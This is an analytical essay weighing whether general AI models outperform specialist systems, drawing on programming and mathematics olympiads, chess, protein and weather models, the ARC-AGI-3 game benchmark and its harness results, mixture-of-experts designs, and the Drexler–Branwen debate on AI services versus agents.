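Besides the no free lunch theorem, Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to ecology, where an organism with traits for several habitats never has the ideal combination for any of them. They also cite negative transfer in machine learning, which happens when tasks compete for a network's capacity or when an adjustment that helps one task harms another. Their main example is AlphaFold, and they ran no experiments.

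They think their view is compatible with Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a good protein system, but they think the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. This distinction is useful because comparing a hand-designed system with one that learns for itself tests the value of expert knowledge without testing whether it helps to specialise.

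Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a generalist might match the specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending different tasks to different parts of itself. Defenders of the argument could use this exception to explain away any generalist's victory unless somebody checks whether the winning system does this.

It is also unclear what would count as a comparison with equal resources. Suppose an hour of training on one task is worth a fraction t of an hour on any other. A generalist that divides 1,000 hours evenly among ten tasks then has the equivalent of 100 + 900t hours on each. If t is 0.2, the generalist's 280 equivalent hours per task lose to a specialist with 1,000 hours on one task but beat a specialist with 100. Someone who needs all ten tasks done could train ten specialists for 1,000 hours each, but this would take ten times as many hours as training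 the generalist.

A specialist also needs enough training material for its task. If only 100 hours exist, it can repeat them but will soon learn little more, while a generalist can go on learning from other material. The Toyota robots had roughly this problem, with few demonstrations of each new task. For proteins and laundry, t may be close to zero, in which case breadth brings no benefit however scarce the data are.

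### Programming and mathematics olympiads

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a specialist with a later generalist in programming. OpenAI built the specialist from o1, a general language model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It trained o1 further on programming problems and added a hand-designed procedure for choosing among its answers. The result was named o1-ioi, after the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The table gives ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests.

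| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1,807 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2,214 |
| Early version of o3, a later general model | 2,724 |

Within one generation of models, specialising gave a lead of 541 points, which on this kind of scale means finishing ahead about 96% of the time. But o3 then gained almost as much again without any selection procedure designed for programming.

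At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi competed under the same rules as the students. It wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. The selection procedure grouped programs that behaved alike on test inputs, ranked the groups by a formula tuned on earlier olympiads, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. Picking 50 programs per problem at random would have averaged 156. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, which wrote about 1,000 programs for each. OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had done the most computation, and they scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

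The two models differed in more than breadth. OpenAI trained o3 later than o1-ioi, with more reinforcement learning and more recent data, and o3 may well have had more practice at programming. It had fewer attempts at each problem, though, which makes its score more impressive. So the comparison shows that a newer general model can outperform an older specialist, but not that breadth helped it do so.

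More than half of o1-ioi's advantage over o1 came from a step that engineers had added by hand, which rejected programs that failed the public tests. o3 learnt to check its own work more thoroughly. When it had trouble verifying a fast program, it often wrote a second one that was slow but simple enough to trust, and compared their outputs. Here training replaced expert design, as the bitter lesson would predict, but the comparison did not test the value of focusing on programming.

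Mathematics followed a similar course. In 2024, Google DeepMind gave that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems to two specialist systems. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, and AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems then took up to three days to solve some problems, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

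In 2025, Deep Think, an advanced version of DeepMind's general model Gemini, read the International Mathematical Olympiad problems in ordinary English and solved five of the six within the contest's time limit. Its 35 points were enough for gold, and an experimental general model from OpenAI got the same score. The problems were different from those of 2024. Although Deep Think was a general model, DeepMind had prepared it for the contest by training it on proofs and giving it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems.

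By July 2026, general models had moved on to research. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a 1970s problem about networks. The specialists still have an advantage that the scores don't show, because they write proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. A person has to check a proof written in English and may miss a mistake.

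### Where specialists lead

Specialist systems play chess far better than general language models. Stockfish, a free chess engine, is far stronger than any human player. General language models sometimes have trouble following the rules. At an exhibition tournament on Google's Kaggle platform in August 2025, one of them lost all four games of a match against o3 because it kept proposing illegal moves.

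Stockfish is narrower than a language model, but it also searches millions of positions per second and has been trained on enormous numbers of positions to evaluate them. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind tested the effect of such training without search. They trained a transformer on ten million games in which Stockfish had evaluated the positions. It reached grandmaster level in fast games against people online without searching ahead. Language models are therefore bad at chess because they have had the wrong training for it and don't search as an engine does, not because they are transformers. But the chess transformer could only play chess, and it was still weaker than Stockfish.

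AlphaFold's advantage comes partly from its design. A protein is a chain that folds into a shape, and if two links in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein. DeepMind built AlphaFold to use such patterns and trained it on the known structures of about 170,000 proteins. A model trained mainly on text has neither this design nor enough data of this kind, so if it failed to match AlphaFold, we would learn little about how much performance a system loses by being general.

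The third version of AlphaFold, from 2024, also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind reported that, for several of these combinations, it was more accurate than existing specialised tools. It was also newer than those tools and had a different design, so some of the gain may not come from its wider range. Still, widening its range did not prevent it from outperforming narrower systems.

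Weather forecasting shows the same pattern. DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, learnt from about four decades of past weather. It beat the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a physics-based simulation, on 90% of 1,380 measures. It also produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute, but it relied on the traditional system for an estimate of the current weather. In 2025 the centre put its own learned system into regular service alongside its simulation. The same year, Microsoft researchers described Aurora, a model they trained on many kinds of weather and climate data and then fine-tuned separately for air pollution, ocean waves, storm tracks and high-resolution weather. They reported that it beat operational forecasts in all four.

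Aurora is a generalist only among forecasting models. Air pollution and ocean waves both depend on the wind, so training on one is likely to help with the other, but a task like folding laundry has no such link to them.

A specialist's advantage sometimes comes mostly from access to information. FenderBender's *Partly Tests Interpreter 3 Against Leading AI Models* reports a comparison by Partly, a company that makes an AI model for car repair. Partly's model identified the exact variant of 19 in every 20 cars. The best general model, which had only the vehicle's identification number and the open web, identified 4 in every 20. Partly's model found the right part first in 75% of cases, compared with 63% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 62% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

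The company Partly ran this test on its own product, which draws on licensed data from more than 50 makes of vehicle. A mechanic without that data would also have trouble naming the part. Testing whether specialised training matters as well would require giving the general models the same data.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

Chess and car parts are poor tests of adaptability, because a specialist can prepare for them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, tries to test players on tasks they couldn't have prepared for. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small video games, 110 of them private. Each game shows a grid of coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Players get no explanation of the controls, the rules or the aim.

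The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely on basic ideas, such as the idea that objects persist and collide. To test whether two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If one existed, the games probably had too much in common.

A player's score on a level depends on how many actions it took. If a typical successful person needs h actions and the player needs a, the score is

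$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for beating people. Twice as many actions as a person gives 25%, and ten times as many gives 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, they are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the total. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, more than one that finishes the whole game with twice as many actions.

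The foundation says that people can solve every game, but it required only two of the ten people who tried each game to finish it. The human baseline for the number of actions also excludes people who didn't complete the level.

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. An agent could get that score by matching people on the first level of about four of the test's 55 games and failing everything else. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is with the 7.8% GPT-5.6 Sol scored under the same conditions, although many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Sol's score with Astra's other score of 99.9%.

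The two scores for Astra come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and a task. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model using the Standard harness carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The table shows scores on the same hidden games at different settings for how much the model reasons.

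| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting made little difference. Astra could evidently work out nearly all the games, and it did worse under the Standard harness mostly because it lost its earlier reasoning. A person would have a similar problem if, between moves, they forgot everything they hadn't written in a notebook.

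Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' warnings that Astra's record scores depend on heavy optimisation of its prompts. That criticism seems misplaced for this benchmark, because keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games. OpenAI also found in July that the same two features tripled GPT-5.6's score. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

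The results differ when the support is fitted to the games. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on other games. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that scored 100% on the public games, but those are easier than the hidden ones, and a program can score 100% on them by replaying a person's moves.

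So 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while 99.9% better measures what Astra can learn with its memory working normally. Neither figure shows how much practice Astra had at similar games, which Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account.

Such practice can be hard to detect. The foundation suspects that developers' models had effectively practised for its two earlier benchmarks, perhaps on large numbers of artificial puzzles. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own colour code, in which 3 means green, although nobody had told it the code or named the benchmark. The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately unlike the public ones, which should limit the value of practice. But OpenAI had been studying the benchmark closely by July, so Astra's position was not quite the same as that of a person taking the test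 for the first time.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to still need more exploration than people even after it could finish the games. OpenAI quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. TNW reports that his colleague Mike Knoop thinks there is not yet enough evidence to call Astra AGI. They can both be right, since the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite endings.

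Counting actions also leaves out the cost of thinking. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. People were still far ahead if resources include money.

Cost also matters in comparing generalists with specialists. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize reported results for ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark, which uses puzzles instead of games. The winner of its competition was a small model that a team at Nvidia had trained on artificial puzzles and that kept training during the test. It scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle. The best general model then available commercially, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. The two models were tested on different hidden puzzles, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the specialist scored nearly two-thirds as high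 for an eleventh of the price.

### Whether a generalist is a collection of specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues suggest that successful generalists may consist of specialists. If so, much of their argument would still hold. As evidence, they point to networks that send each input to specialised subsets of their parameters. In this design, usually called mixture of experts, some layers have several parallel parts, the "experts", and a small component called a router chooses which to use. Mixtral, a model that the French company Mistral described in 2024, has eight experts in each layer and uses two at a time. Only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active at any moment, so it does less computation than an ordinary network of the same total size.

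The router chooses experts for each word or piece of a word, in every layer, rather than once for a whole question. Mistral's researchers looked for experts in particular subjects and found no obvious ones. Papers on biology and philosophy used much the same experts, and the choice seemed to depend more on syntax, such as the indentation in computer code. OLMoE, another model from 2024 with 64 smaller experts per layer, shows more specialisation by subject. How far experts specialise by subject therefore depends on the design. Saving computation is a good reason to use experts even if tasks don't interfere with one another.

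Specialist models can also be used to train a general one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate specialists from one general model, in fields such as mathematics, programming and searching for information. It then used the specialists' answers to train a single model, which performed only slightly worse than each specialist in its own field. Further reinforcement learning removed most of the gap.

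This result partly supports Goldfeder and colleagues, since the generalist acquired its skills from specialists. It also counts against the idea that specialists must stay separate, because one network acquired all of their skills with little loss. But these fields all involve reasoning in text, so the result may not extend to tasks like predicting how proteins fold or folding laundry.

*ARC-AGI-3* makes the related criticism that the reasoning models available in early 2026 work well only in fields where they already have broad knowledge and where developers can check answers automatically during training. On this view, their apparent breadth comes from many separate investments, each in one field. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is evidence against the strongest version of that view, though games are also easy to check automatically.

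A general model can also write specialist programs as it needs them. ARC Prize tested Astra with a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find a way through. It then added three more, which handled combat, predicted the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Each program was useless outside that game. ARC Prize gave its first competition prize for ARC-AGI-3 to a much smaller language model that also plays by writing and running programs.

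In this case the general model did the hard part, since it identified that the guards moved in patterns and that a program could predict them, though one could still describe such a system as a collection of specialists. A person who uses a calculator for long division doesn't become a specialist in arithmetic, and a language model that learnt to call Stockfish would play superb chess without understanding it any better.

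### Services and agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, gave the fullest argument for general capability without a general agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. He argued that AI research produces systems that perform tasks, and that developing such systems is itself a series of tasks, such as collecting data and designing, training and testing a network. As AI takes over more of these tasks, people will be able to get new services quickly.

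Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. If someone needs a translation, a translation service provides it. If they need something no existing service can do, a service for developing services builds one that can. The collection can then do anything that one general agent could, although each service has a limited job and limited resources. It adapts by developing new services, so no single service has to be adaptable enough for every task. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly propose combining the best available specialists into systems, with engineers designing how the specialists coordinate.

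The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such an arrangement would not last. His first reason is economic. A tool gives advice and waits for a person to act on it, while an agent acts on its own. A trading program that needs a person's approval for every trade will lose money to one that doesn't, so firms will keep giving their systems more freedom.

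His second reason is that a system that can choose its actions can also choose what to look at, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem, so it will tend to become more intelligent than a system that passively receives data. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a player who only watched would never find out what the keys do. Another example is o3, which learned on its own to write a second program and compare the results.

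But Branwen's argument favours agents over tools, and it doesn't show that generalists are better than specialists. A chess engine only plays chess, yet it has some of the freedom he describes because it chooses which moves to examine. Drexler's services could also act and explore within their own jobs. Branwen's argument would support a single broad agent only if there were also reason to think that dividing work among specialists has significant disadvantages.

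Astra scored up to 99.9% when it kept its reasoning and at most 62.7% when it had only its own notes. This suggests that specialists working together may lose much of what each has worked out if they communicate through brief written reports. Engineers might reduce the loss by designing better reports or by letting the specialists share their internal representations. However, the more the specialists share, the harder it becomes to say that they are separate systems.
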